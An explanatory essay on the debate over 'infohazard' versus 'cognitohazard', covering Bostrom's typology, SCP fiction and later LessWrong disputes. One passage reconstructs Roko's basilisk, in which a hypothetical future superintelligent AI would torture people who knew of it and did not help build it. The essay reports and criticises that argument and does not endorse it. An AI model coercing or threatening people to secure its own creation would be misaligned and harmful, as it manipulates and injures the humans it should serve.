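# Georgia Ray's "A point of clarification on infohazard terminology" (2020)

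## Bostrom's definition and the two uses of "infohazard"

An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk that comes from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Information Hazards* (2011), and people who study biological weapons and other large-scale threats adopted it to discuss findings that might be dangerous to publish. By 2020 some people were also using "infohazard" more narrowly, for information that harms whoever learns it. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is an infohazard in Bostrom's sense but usually not in the narrower one, because reading it does the reader no harm.

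Georgia Ray, who writes online as eukaryote, described the clash in *A point of clarification on infohazard terminology*, a short post published on 2 February 2020 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of new technology. She wanted "infohazard" to keep Bostrom's meaning and proposed another word, "cognitohazard", for the narrower one. Ray came to the term from biosecurity, a field in which dangerous publications are a practical problem. According to her blog's *About* page, she studied microbiology as an undergraduate at The Evergreen State College, has a master's degree in biodefense from George Mason University, and works mainly in biosecurity and independent research. In her 2019 series *The Germy Paradox*, which grew out of her first year of graduate school, she asks why so few states have run biological weapons programs if such weapons are as cheap and deadly as people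 fear.

### The definition

Bostrom defines an information hazard as "a risk that arises from the dissemination or ...". This wording appears in both his 2009 draft and the published paper.

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk, and a risk depends on circumstances. A pathogen's sequence is hazardous because it might reach someone who can use it. Potential dissemination counts, so the hazard exists before anyone leaks or publishes the sequence. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that a finding can be dangerous if a rogue state has it but harmless if a would-be terrorist does, since the terrorist may lack the money, equipment or practical skill to exploit it. In everyday use, the word tends to mean the information itself rather than the risk. The LessWrong wiki, for instance, defines an information hazard as "some true information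 that could harm people".

The last part of the definition covers information that enables an agent to do harm, such as a blueprint, and information that causes harm without any ill-disposed agent. Bostrom excludes harm caused by orders. A dictator who says "Invade that country!" transmits some information, but the harm comes from the command.

Bostrom also excludes false information because many of the ways it harms people are obvious. For example, someone who believes that a carcinogenic drug is safe may take it. But a false belief can still contribute to an information hazard. Bostrom imagines a man named Bob who believes a certain scripture is literally true and intends to do whatever it demands, but does not know that it demands that he drink sea water. Anyone who tells Bob about this passage gives him true information about what the scripture says, which harms him because of his false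 belief.

"Harm" here means harm to someone, whether or not the world is worse off on balance. If the police find out where a criminal is hiding, they can arrest him. Bostrom would not ordinarily call the possibility of a rightful arrest a risk, but there is an information hazard from the criminal's point of view. Even for a single person, the harm need not outweigh the good. Bostrom describes a dying mother whose only son has died in a distant war. The arrival of a letter with the news is a hazard because, if it comes in time, she will spend her last days in despair. Yet she might need the news to change her will, and according to some moral theories, a life is worse for being lived in ignorance of the things that matter most to it. So calling something an information hazard leaves open whether anyone should withhold it.

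### Two ways of sorting hazards

Bostrom sorts hazards twice, once by the form in which the information travels and once by the kind of damage it does.

The forms that come to mind most readily are data hazards and idea hazards. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a pathogen's genome or the plans for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such details. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a rival who sees a working bomb learns that building one is possible.

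Attention hazards arise even when the information is already published. An adversary has countless ways to do harm, and a public debate about defending against viral attacks can lead him to focus on viruses. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom gives the example of Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom describes as rather dull but which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

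A template hazard comes from an example that people copy, often without noticing, such as a bad role model or a firm's internal organization that a competitor imitates. A signaling hazard comes from what an action reveals about the person who does it. For example, serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots because they fear looking like crackpots themselves, which leaves the subject without its best researchers. An evocation hazard comes from how something is told. A vivid account of an event can set off psychological processes that a dry account would not.

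The second scheme has six main groups, most of them with several subtypes.

| Group | How the harm comes about | An example from Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | An enemy or competitor gains an advantage, or one's own knowledge weakens one's position | A burglar learns when the owners will return |
| Risks to social organization and markets | Knowledge upsets shared expectations or makes bargains impossible | Buyers of health insurance know their genetic risks and insurers do not |
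| Risks of irrationality and error | Information works on biases, false beliefs or weak self-control | A recovering alcoholic reads a vivid account of a fine wine |
| Risks to valuable states and activities | Knowledge spoils a mood, a pleasure or an outlook | A relative gives away the result of a soccer match |
| Risks from information technology systems | Inputs disrupt a system, or a working system serves a harmful purpose | A government database helps a later regime find its opponents |
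| Risks from development | Progress in a field creates dangerous capabilities | Basic physics prepared the way for nuclear weapons |

Neither scheme classifies hazards by who is harmed. Harm to the knower, the person who receives or holds the information, appears in several of the groups under different names. A blackmailer has no power over his target until she learns what he knows about her, which Bostrom calls a commitment hazard. When Stalin's second wife killed herself in 1932, officials attributed her death to appendicitis, and those who knew the real cause were in danger because they knew it. Bostrom calls this a knowing-too-much hazard. The alcoholic faces a temptation hazard and the dying mother a disappointment hazard. Bostrom names each of these cases, but his paper has no word that means simply "you may be worse off for hearing this," which may be one reason why people used the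 general term.

Bostrom presents his paper as a catalogue. He does not try to establish how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information, and he leaves policy analysis outside its scope. In his closing discussion he writes that the best response is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may be so large that society still invests too little in it. When a response is necessary, it need not be secrecy. A person who fears spoilers can stop reading reviews, and when partial information is dangerous, the remedy may be to supply more. He also quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, an advocate of openness in military research, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status from it and so have their own reasons to see publication as a threat.

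Bostrom sketches two attitudes toward free inquiry without choosing between them. Universities could give up their unconditional commitment to truth and let more impartial outsiders help decide which fields to promote, leave alone or impede. Or they could stay committed to free inquiry because attempts to control it have historically been dangerous too. He adds that perhaps the strongest reason to refuse all exceptions is itself an information hazard, the risk that convenient exceptions would erode fragile norms of honest inquiry and reporting.

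### The two uses Ray heard

Ray had heard people use "infohazard" in Bostrom's sense quite casually when they talked about dual-use research of concern, a term from biosecurity policy. According to *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, described dual-use research in 2007 as legitimate work in the life sciences that could yield information open to misuse against public health. That description covers a great deal of biology. Lewis and colleagues note that even discovering how a common drug works could help someone make a pathogen resistant to it. "Of concern" narrows the term to research whose results someone could directly misuse to do serious harm. A 2014 US government policy applied only to seven kinds of experiment on certain dangerous organisms and toxins. Lewis and colleagues think it is easy to imagine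 hazardous work that would fall outside that policy.

Dual-use research of concern is thus a class of research projects within one branch of science, while an information hazard can come from any kind of information, even a soccer result. The two categories overlap when published results might enable someone to cause harm. In those cases, the likely victims are members of the public, and the scientist who reads the paper is in no special danger.

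Ray heard the narrow use in what she calls "more esoteric conversations", where an infohazard meant information that may harm the person who knows it. Her examples range from a catchy tune that gets stuck in one's head to an image, from a short story, that kills anyone who sees it. She does not report who took part in these conversations or how often she heard the word used this way. In a later comment on *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info*, another LessWrong post about the word, she recalls only that she had encountered people who were confused by the two meanings. One reader of her 2020 post similarly recalled hearing "hey, info hazard" in reply to remarks that brought up an unpleasant association. This evidence is anecdotal, but it shows that the narrow use existed.

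Ray gives published evidence of the broad use in a footnote that lists five works. She describes them by author instead of title, and three of the descriptions are specific enough to identify the work. She calls one an academic paper by staff of the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University and the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that Bostrom directed. This is almost certainly the paper by Lewis and colleagues, who quote Bostrom's definition without the words about potential dissemination and argue that biological information is overtaking biological materials as the main security concern.

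Kevin Esvelt's *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) fits the description of the opinion piece by a synthetic biologist. Esvelt, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was writing about a team that had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA and published its methods. He calls the episode an information hazard because it spread true information that could cause harm, and he cites Bostrom for the idea. He says specialists already knew such an assembly was possible, but news coverage spelled out the implications for everyone else, which would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's terms.

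The third match is *Engineered pathogens* (2019), a magazine article on synthetic biology by Cassidy Nelson of the Future of Humanity Institute. It quotes Bostrom's definition in full. Ray's other two references are another piece by Bostrom and one by Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk.

The three identifiable works all concern danger to the public, and none uses the term to mean harm to the reader. They show that specialists were using Bostrom's sense in print before Ray wrote, but those specialists were a small group. Nelson and most of Lewis's co-authors worked at Bostrom's institute, and Esvelt, who did not, took the term from Bostrom's paper. The footnote therefore supports Ray's claim that the people who coined the word were using it professionally, but it does not show what "infohazard" meant to anyone else.

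Ray summarizes the broad sense of "infohazard" as "any kind of information that could be harmful in some fashion". She is right that the term covers hazards of any severity (a paper cut, as she puts it, is still an injury), and Bostrom's examples range from spoilers to nuclear war. But her summary leaves out his restriction to true information. Three of her four examples would satisfy it: instructions for a nuclear bomb, a sign that someone belongs to a marginalized group, and a television spoiler. The fourth is an extremist ideology, which may well be false. Bostrom does have a category called ideological hazard, but there the harm comes from true information that meets false or incomplete beliefs, as it did with Bob.

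The omission barely affects Ray's distinction, which depends on whom the information harms, but it does change how much each category covers. A false rumor that torments the person who believes it would count as an infohazard under her wording but not under Bostrom's. Bostrom's restriction to true information also fits some of his own examples poorly. These include an advertising jingle that loops in the mind and a 1997 Japanese cartoon whose flashing lights sent 685 children to hospital, and it is hard to see how a jingle or a flash of light could be true.

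## Ray's proposal and the cases that test it

Ray's post runs to only a few hundred words, and she does not set out her reasoning formally. It comes down to this:

1. People use "infohazard" both for harmful information in general and for the part of it that harms the knower.
2. This double use confuses people.
3. The general sense has the better claim to the word, because the people who coined it use it that way in their work.
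4. Information that harms the knower still needs a name.
5. So "infohazard" should keep its general sense, and information that harms the knower should go by another name, "cognitohazard".

The second premise does not follow from the first. English speakers use "drink" for any beverage and for alcohol in particular, and the context usually makes clear which they mean. Context may not settle the meaning of "infohazard", since someone who calls a document an infohazard might be asking a colleague not to share it or warning him not to read it. Ray's post more or less takes the fourth premise for granted. The best support for it is probably practical, since people who want to avoid such information need a shorter term than a list of Bostrom's types.

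Ray treats cognitohazards as a subset of infohazards, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two a piece of information is. Her scheme has no name for infohazards that don't harm the person who knows them.

Ray's wording leaves it somewhat unclear which infohazards count as cognitohazards. In one place she describes a cognitohazard as information that "harms the knower", and in another as information that could "specifically" harm the knower, which might exclude anything that also harms other people. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, published a few days after Ray's post, describes the subset more strictly, as information that risks harming only the knower and as a direct result of knowing it. "Only" seems too strict, because an alcoholic who relapses after reading about wine is harmed even if his family suffers too. But her definition needs a condition like "direct",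 because otherwise the plans for a bomb would be a cognitohazard if their designer could die in a war that the bomb made possible.

### Ray's examples

Ray's mildest example is the catchy tune, or earworm. Another is the sentence "You just lost the game." The Game is a running joke in which anyone who thinks of the Game loses it, so the sentence becomes true when a player hears it. A more serious example is an easy method of suicide, which is dangerous for a suicidal person to learn.

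The deadly image is the "basilisk", a fractal in David Langford's story "BLIT" (1988). In Ansible's *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, Langford explains that he had been reading about the failings of pattern-recognition software. He imagined a picture that would crash the brain's visual system as it tried to process the image, just as a malicious file crashes a computer.

Ray's longest example is about Swedish Fish, a chewy candy. Amazon will deliver a five-pound bag of them at any time, and she writes that fully taking in this fact is "specifically a danger to you", then admits that she means herself. She contrasts this with detailed schematics for a nuclear weapon, where the danger is that the person who studies them will use them to hurt others, not that they will hurt him.

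The candy example also shows that whether information is a cognitohazard depends on who hears it. Someone who hates Swedish Fish can safely learn about the five-pound bag. If someone yelled the news into a crowd whose tastes were unknown, Ray would call it "a potential cognitohazard". That is a slightly odd use of "potential", because a hazard is already a risk. If 2% of people cannot resist the candy, a random crowd of a hundred has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of including at least one of them. The news is therefore already a hazard for the crowd as a whole, even though most of its members are in no danger.

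In the script of the educational video *Can knowledge hurt you?*, Liu and Writer use bulk candy to illustrate a finer division, which they take from a 2020 lecture by Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute. Some information endangers the knower by its nature, and their example is anything one has read on the internet and wishes one had not. Other information does harm only by acting on a particular state of mind. A spoiler hurts only a reader who wants suspense, and the candy hurts only someone it tempts. Ray's word covers both kinds. They are hard to separate, since a web page that disturbs one reader will not bother another. Langford's fictional image may be the only example so far that harms every viewer.

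### The word in SCP fiction

Ray took "cognitohazard" from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project about a secret organization that captures and contains supernatural objects. The project's use of the word differs somewhat from hers, although she writes that they are the same. SCP Wiki's *Glossary of Terms* defines a cognitohazard as something dangerous to perceive, through any of the senses, and specifies that merely hearing about it has no anomalous effect. An infohazard, in the same glossary, takes effect whenever someone refers to it or describes it, so people can spread it by talking. SCP Wiki's *Dr. Mackenzie's Glossary of Terms*, a more informal list, makes the same distinction between what is "dangerous to sense or perceive" and what is "dangerous to know about".

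By these definitions, Langford's image is a cognitohazard, but the news about Swedish Fish is an infohazard. So the fiction uses "infohazard" for much of what Ray wants to call a cognitohazard. Contributors can edit the wiki, so the entries may have been different in February 2020. But perceiving something does differ from knowing it, and Ray's examples include both. For instance, people get an earworm by hearing or remembering the tune, not by being told that the song is catchy.

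### How the notion fits Bostrom's types

Most of Ray's examples have a place in Bostrom's typology. The candy is a temptation hazard, and the earworm and the Game are distraction hazards. Spoiler and disappointment hazards also harm the knower by definition, since the harm is the knower's lost suspense or grief at the news. Neuropsychological hazards do too when the damage is to the knower's own mind. Bostrom defines these as harms that information does because of the particular way human brains are built, and that a more idealized mind would not suffer. He connects them with an old motif in myth and literature, in which merely seeing something injures the viewer, as with Medusa. Langford's image belongs to that tradition.

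Other types fit only in part. A biasing hazard is information that triggers or amplifies a bias. In a study that Bostrom cites, people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated how many countries there are in Africa. Those who had seen a higher number tended to give a higher estimate, although the number was plainly irrelevant. The participants learned something true, the number on the wheel, and their estimates got worse. A bad guess about Africa does little harm, but if an irrelevant figure skews a doctor's judgment of a dose, the patient suffers, and the doctor may never notice.

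Knowing-too-much hazards present a different difficulty. There the knower is always the victim, but other people do the harm.

One of Bostrom's types can include some hazards that Ray would call cognitohazards and others that she wouldn't, so "cognitohazard" doesn't correspond to any list of his types.

The table below uses made-up numbers to show which information Ray's sorting picks out. The first figure in each cell is the information's value to the person who has it, and the second is the value to everyone else of that person having it.

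| | Good for everyone else | Bad for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| **Good for the knower** | A villager learns that the well is contaminated and warns the others (+10, +50) | Someone learns how to make nuclear weapons from household materials (+5, −1,000) |
| **Bad for the knower** | A surgeon learns that her hands are no longer steady enough to operate (−20, +40) | A recovering alcoholic reads about a fine wine and relapses (−30, −15) |

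Both cases in the bottom row are cognitohazards. The surgeon loses her career and some of her self-respect, but her patients gain more than she loses, so the total is positive and most people would want her to find out. Bostrom's broader category also includes the nuclear secret. It can even include the case in the top left corner, because the figures there are net totals and some people may still lose, as the man who sells the water may be ruined by the news about the well.

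The nuclear example comes from *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. Anyone offered the secret has a selfish reason to accept it, since they could use it or sell it, but society would much rather nobody knew it than everybody did. For the bottom row, Yudkowsky suggests testing whether the hearer would say "Don't tell me that" and might pay a penny not to hear it. This test works well for spoilers but less well for the alcoholic, who may very much want to read about the wine, and it doesn't help someone who doesn't know what is coming.

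### Hard cases

After Stalin's wife died, two doctors refused to sign the certificate giving appendicitis as the cause of death. According to Bostrom, a court later condemned them to death in a trial allegedly about something else, and the state executed them. Their knowledge contributed to their deaths but did not harm them by itself. A doctor who believed the cause was appendicitis could have signed honestly. In a case like this, someone who knows the truth and hides it well may be safer than someone the authorities wrongly suspect of knowing it. Bostrom's other examples include the European witch hunts, in which a woman's alleged knowledge of the occult may have been enough to put her at risk.

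One could say that the doctors were killed because their persecutors knew that these two knew the truth and would not lie about it. On Ray's plainest wording, the case is still a cognitohazard, because the information harmed the people who knew it. It is not one if knowing the information has to do the harm directly. This stricter reading seems better, because forgetting the cause of death would not have saved the doctors once the authorities had marked them out, whereas forgetting the tune cures an earworm.

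A hint that someone belongs to a marginalized group, which Ray lists among infohazards in general, also does its harm through other people. The person harmed is the one described, who has usually known the fact without being hurt by it. The danger begins when a hostile person learns it too, and knowing it doesn't harm that person either. The information is therefore not a cognitohazard for either of them, however much harm it does. Applying Ray's term requires distinguishing the person who has the information from the person it is about, which is easy to forget when they are the same person.

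In Bostrom's example of the dying mother, the letter telling her that her son has died causes her despair without anyone else having to act. She may still be better off knowing, but a hazard need not be harmful on balance, so the letter is a cognitohazard even if she ought to have it. Bostrom adds that people often learn bad news eventually. Delaying the letter can prevent the mother's grief only because she is about to die. If she were going to live for years, she would hear of the death at some point, and the delay would just postpone her grief.

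He also allows for the reverse case, in which knowledge makes a life worse without causing distress. If people are better off when they get what they want, then someone who wants not to know something is worse off for knowing it, even if the knowledge doesn't upset them. What counts as a cognitohazard therefore depends on a theory of well-being, and Ray does not choose one in the short post.

The Japanese cartoon that sent 685 children to hospital in 1997 was an episode of *Pokémon*. According to *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children*, the trigger was a six-second sequence in which red and blue lights alternated at 12 hertz. Reading that description would not endanger a child, because it does not reproduce the flashing that did the harm. The news of the son's death, by contrast, would hurt his mother in any wording and any language she understood.

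The broadcast fits the SCP definition of a cognitohazard almost perfectly and fits Ray's badly, since the children did not need to know anything to fall ill. Yet her examples include a tune and a deadly picture, which suggests that she means exposure as well as knowledge. Both may have caused harm in 1997. Bostrom notes that between 5% and 10% of viewers had mild symptoms and that some of these may have been epidemic hysteria, in which symptoms spread from person to person without a physical cause. For those viewers, the harm could have come from learning, correctly, that other children were sick.

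The case also shows that people may not know they are vulnerable. *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings* reports that some of the affected children had no earlier diagnosis of epilepsy. These children could not have known to look away. Japan and Britain drew up guidelines that restrict flashes faster than three per second and flashes that fill more than a quarter of the screen, so broadcasters could protect viewers without keeping anything secret. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* links the rules to a fall in seizures from television in Japan, though that is a correlation.

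An extremist ideology, which Ray also lists as an infohazard, may harm both the convert and the people he attacks. It can count as a cognitohazard only if the term allows for victims other than the knower. The convert may also deny that the ideology has harmed him. Bostrom points out that good ideologies are hard to tell from bad ones, and that a radical one may be right, as abolition is in a society that keeps slaves. Calling an ideology a cognitohazard therefore requires judging the ideology first, whereas calling an earworm one requires no such judgment. If the doctrine is false, it also falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard.

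Roko's basilisk is an even harder case, because much of the danger depends on whether an argument works. A LessWrong user called Roko posted it in July 2010, and Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* reconstructs the reasoning. In that reconstruction, a future superintelligent AI would have wanted to exist sooner. It cannot change the past, but people who can predict its behavior may respond to the prediction now. A policy of torturing those who knew about it and did not help would therefore put pressure on them before it was built. The threat can work only on people who have thought of it, so hearing the argument is supposed to be what puts a person at risk. The name "basilisk" comes from Langford's story. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that Roko was arguing against building such an AI, although many retellings present his argument as an appeal for donations.

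Other LessWrong users mostly rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, torturing people for their past decisions would use resources and gain it nothing. Some theories of rational choice allow an agent to keep such threats and promises, but even then the AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never carried it out. Yudkowsky added that nobody knows enough about such an AI for the blackmail to begin.

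Yudkowsky nevertheless deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. He later said he had never thought Roko was right, but he feared that someone might repair the argument, and he saw no benefit to readers in any version of it. Let B be what a reader gains from seeing the argument, p the probability that some version of the threat works, L the loss if it does, and D the distress of reading it. The value to the reader is then B − pL − D. If B is zero, this is negative for any p above zero, so Yudkowsky could disregard how plausible the argument was. But the same reasoning would justify banning a chain letter that threatens bad luck. It is also not obvious that B is zero. One reader of *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* argued that people who have met the argument before are less likely to panic if someone uses it on them.

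Many outsiders concluded from the ban that LessWrong believed in the basilisk. *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards*, a later LessWrong post, proposes the phrase "infohazardous if true" to prevent this kind of mistake. If the idea is false, there is little point in spreading it, and if it is true, it does harm, so a person can decline to repeat it without believing it.

The phrase suits the threatened torture, which could happen only if the argument worked. It doesn't suit the distress, because a person only has to take the argument seriously to be frightened by it. Roko wrote that the idea had given terrible nightmares to one person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organization. A good refutation would help a frightened reader most, but for several years the ban made it hard to find one on LessWrong.

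## The argument over which meaning keeps the word

Ray first called information that harms the knower a "memetic hazard", another phrase from SCP fiction. She replaced the term soon after publishing the post because of a comment by MichaelA, who was writing about information hazards for Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk.

### "Memetic hazard" and its rivals

MichaelA agreed that Ray was right to correct people who thought "infohazard" meant only information that harms the person who knows it, but he objected to the new name, "memetic hazard." A meme is an idea or other unit of culture that people pass on, and many memes are false, so the name sounds like it covers harm to anyone from any kind of idea. That class is wider than Bostrom's information hazards, and Ray wanted a name for a narrower one. MichaelA knew that some people already used the phrase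 in Ray's sense, but he thought the wider class deserved a name too and that "memetic hazard" was the obvious one.

Shovelain and Gómez Emilsson had already used "meme hazard" for the wider class in *Why Care About Meme Hazards and Thoughts on How to Handle Them*. They argue that any ethical policy on what to spread should also consider false claims and mistaken beliefs. MichaelA was helping to rework their ideas and had planned to publish the result that week.

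Ray replied that people who gave her feedback had warned her the phrase was unclear, but she had not known it had another sensible meaning. She worried that a sudden change would confuse readers or make the distinction look unimportant. She made the change anyway and added a note explaining it.

Will Bradshaw, who had worked on information hazards for some time, thought Convergence should be the one to give way. He said "memetic hazard" was a fairly well-established name for harm to the knower, in several places besides SCP, and that several people had asked him how memetic hazards relate to information hazards. This is modest evidence, since it shows that the phrase was in circulation, but people who have to ask about a term may not have a settled meaning for it. Bradshaw also doubted that the wider class needed a name, since everyone knows that falsehoods do harm.

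Bradshaw's main argument was about the risk of changing terms. He thought someone who has just invented a bad term should drop it quickly, before others adopt it. People who inherit a bad term can accept it or try to replace it, but a failed attempt leaves two terms where there was one. Suppose a new term has probability q of displacing the old one, success brings a benefit G, and failure does harm C by adding confusion. The attempt is worthwhile only if qG > (1 − q)C. If q is 10%, the benefit has to be more than nine times the harm. Bradshaw gave no numbers, but he thought the risk was usually not worth taking unless the old term was very bad or the leading people in a field would agree to switch together.

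Bradshaw thought Convergence's plan was worse than an ordinary renaming, because it would give an existing name to a different thing and leave the original thing needing a new one. Anyone who then met "memetic hazard" in an old document would have to work out whether its author meant the old sense or the new one. He compared the likely result to the Council of Europe, the European Council and the Council of the European Union, which are three different bodies.

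Bradshaw thought "memetic hazard" was an established name but not a good one. He wanted a term catchy enough to use in real situations and sober and precise enough for technical writing, but he could not find one. "Memetic hazard" is catchy but misleading, while "direct information hazard", which he had taken from Anders Sandberg, is precise but dull. He suggested using Sandberg's term in academic work and perhaps "knowledge hazard" elsewhere.

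"Cognition hazard", the long form of Ray's replacement term, seemed too narrow to him. He would guess that it meant something that harms people by making them brood, or that harms them if they brood on it. A spoiler causes harm instantly, without any brooding, so it would not count under that reading. He was still willing to adopt "cognitohazard" if most people preferred it and Convergence found another name for its own concept, because that would cause the least confusion.

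Another commenter, Dagon, saw no need for a new word because Bostrom's types already cover cases like Ray's candy. Dagon would keep "memetic" for how an idea spreads, whatever its effect on the person who receives it, so there could be memetic temptation hazards and memetic biasing hazards. Ray replied that Bostrom's terms were fine but that people still needed a word for the broad category of "knowing this may hurt you". A general word like "cognitohazard" also lets people warn others while revealing very little, an advantage Ray did not mention. Warning a friend of a "spoiler hazard", by contrast, tells her that the story has a surprise in it.

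In his explainer, which Convergence Analysis published a few days later, MichaelA credits Ray and Bradshaw with prompting him to include the knower-harming subset. He writes that this subset has no established name and that he likes "knowledge hazards" and "direct information hazards", but he doesn't adopt "cognitohazard". He treats the narrow use of "information hazard" as a mistake and adds that the worst hazards usually harm people other than the knower.

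Convergence Analysis also gave up "memetic hazard" for its wider idea, and later that month introduced "memetic downside risks", meaning unintended bad effects that arise as ideas replicate, mutate and compete. Bradshaw's objection had therefore kept Convergence from giving the old phrase a second meaning. But the participants in the discussion still had no common word for information that harms the person who knows it. In a typology that EA Forum's *Information hazard* dates to July 2020, Bradshaw himself called such cases "direct hazards" and said the alternatives "memetic hazards" and "cognitohazards" sounded too esoteric. He sorted most other information hazards into capability hazards, which give people new means of doing harm, and mindset hazards, which are truths that lead people to act badly because of their other beliefs or biases.

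### Yudkowsky's opposite proposal

On 15 July 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed on LessWrong that "infohazard" should keep only its narrow meaning of information that a person would rather not hear. He wanted a new name for information that helps the average person who learns it but does damage if many people know it.

His example of nuclear weapons made from household materials belongs to the second kind. A more realistic example he used was the DNA sequence of smallpox, which he would much prefer nobody knew, though he didn't expect seeing it to harm his own thinking. His standard example of the first kind is a spoiler. People on Reddit hide a book's ending behind a spoiler tag to protect other readers, whereas most people keep secrets for their own advantage.

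Yudkowsky wanted the change because "infohazard" had picked up "strange and mystical connotations" from its use for information that harms the knower. He worried that these would carry over to information that is dangerous in a much more ordinary way. This is a reason to have two words, as Ray would agree, but it doesn't settle which kind of information should keep the old one. One could equally argue that the mystical cases should get the new word. For collectively dangerous information, Yudkowsky first preferred "sociohazard", then "outfohazard", a pun by the commenter shminux, which he found himself turning into "exfohazard".

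Yudkowsky had used the term differently in an earlier exchange with Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He said the ordinary word for knowledge that benefits the person who has it and harms someone else is "secret". He wanted a technical word for the rarer case in which true knowledge harms the person or group that has it. His example was a way for wizards to make antimatter by magic, which would be a disaster for all wizards if they all knew it. He called this a "group infohazard" then, but by 2022 he thought such cases needed their own word.

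In the same exchange, a reader suggested that the Puritans of Massachusetts believed a woman had to have an orgasm to conceive, so learning otherwise might have led them to neglect women's pleasure. Yudkowsky replied that the example relied on the reader's values rather than the Puritans'. He counts a true fact as an infohazard only if people who learn it do worse by their own standards, a condition Bostrom's definition does not include. If the Puritans valued pleasure, they could still pursue it after learning the truth.

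By 2022 there were at least four ways of assigning the names. Buck, in the last row, is a LessWrong user who replied to Yudkowsky.

| | Information that harms the knower | Information that harms other people | Both kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ray** | cognitohazard | no separate name | infohazard |
| **Bradshaw** | direct hazard | capability hazard or mindset hazard | infohazard |
| **Yudkowsky** | infohazard | exfohazard if society loses, secret if only a rival does | no name |
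| **Buck** | cognitohazard | infohazard | no name |

### The replies

One commenter called Bostrom's paper the "Schelling point" for the word, meaning the obvious answer that people settle on without negotiating, but added that "infohazard" usually came up in the sense that fits smallpox. These two points support different definitions. Someone replied that Bostrom's paper includes the case of a job applicant who loses to a rival who knew more, and nobody thinks society should suppress what the rival knew. If the paper fixes the meaning, the word covers all harmful true information, as Ray said. The first commenter more or less conceded this but thought it made little difference in practice, since people will understand someone who calls it infohazardous to write about a particular AI deployment.

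Buck argued instead that collectively destructive information should have the familiar word because he thought it mattered more and came up more often. He suggested "cognitohazard" for the personal kind. He also argued that Yudkowsky has most influence over the people who hear "infohazard" in the narrow sense, so Yudkowsky could persuade them to change more easily than he could persuade everyone else.

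Usage in fiction gives some support to Yudkowsky. One reader knew "infohazard" mainly from stories such as the web novel *Worth the Candle*, where it meant knowledge that harms the knower, and expected novelists to be even harder to persuade than scholars. The reader thought "cognitohazard" would not help, because anyone who didn't already know the difference would assume the two words meant the same thing. The reader also disliked calling something a hazard when it is harmless to the person who hears it, and wrote that if plutocrats who wanted to keep most people poor began calling money a "finance-hazard", it would be an obvious attempt at manipulation. But ordinary English allows this use of "hazard", as when a truck that leaks fuel is called a hazard to other drivers even if its own driver is safe.

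Bradshaw's doubt about the scope of "cognition hazard" proved justified. One reader of Yudkowsky's post thought "cognitohazard" suited basilisks and other things that disrupt a person's thinking, but would never use it for spoilers. Another took it to mean "this will mess up your thinking" and wanted a different word for harm to a person's mood. This reader had found long visits to online groups of depressed or violent people depressing, though no particular fact learned there was. The reader also recalled a report that some Facebook moderators came to believe the conspiracy theories they had to read all day. If repetition caused the harm, it is hard to identify which piece of information was the hazard.

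### The word as a cover for secrecy

The most serious objection to the broad meaning came from a commenter called localdeity, who drew on Taylor's arguments. Bostrom's definition includes information that somebody wants to suppress because it would hurt that person. This is far more common than information that harms whoever learns it. But localdeity thought that most people hear "infohazard" as a warning that the information is dangerous to them. A cult leader who secretly abuses his followers could therefore call information about the abuse an infohazard. His followers would assume he was protecting them, and experts who knew Bostrom's definition might not object, because the claim would be technically correct.

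In another of localdeity's examples, a church decides that its members must not learn that a priest molested children twenty years earlier. Someone who wants to hide this can first imply that the news would destroy the members' faith. If challenged, he can retreat to the much weaker claim that the news would upset many people and that the church should think carefully before releasing anything.

To prevent this, localdeity wanted people to hear "infohazard" on its own as "information that I want suppressed" and to be suspicious of anyone who used it. A speaker with good reasons could give them, or use a more specific phrase such as "social infohazard". An opponent replied that this would require changing what the general public associates with the word, which is much harder than changing the habits of a few experts, and that dishonest people would switch to whichever word sounded best anyway.

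The danger is real, but it isn't clear that it counts against the broad meaning in particular. The cult leader wants his followers to believe that the truth would hurt them, and the narrow meaning expresses exactly that. He would not have to stretch it much, because localdeity noted that learning someone has done wrong is nearly always at least slightly unpleasant. He could still call his crimes an infohazard under Yudkowsky's definition, or a cognitohazard under Ray's. The examples are also hypothetical, and localdeity did not report a case in which the word had helped someone hide wrongdoing.

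A reader in the same thread proposed a simpler remedy, which was to drop the term in concrete cases and explain why the information is dangerous and to whom. In the priest's case, that would mean weighing the members' distress against the danger to other children, and few people would think the distress justified silence.

### Ray's reply and usage since then

Ray found Yudkowsky's post some time after it appeared and wrote that she had never heard anyone say "exfohazard". She thought it unnecessary to insist on a new word for collectively destructive information, and admitted that her own term, "cognitohazard", "also has not caught on". She still favored separate terms because the two kinds of information have different implications, and still thought Bostrom and the people who used "infohazard" in their work should keep the word. In her experience, people in fields such as biodefense occasionally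 used the broad sense, and the narrow sense was quite uncommon, though she allowed that usage in AI might differ.

In her exchange with Yudkowsky, Taylor recalled that Nate Soares of MIRI, an AI research institute, often used "infohazard" for potentially dangerous technological secrets. She had no reason to think that knowing these secrets would harm anyone at MIRI. So the broad sense was in use even at the organization Yudkowsky had founded.

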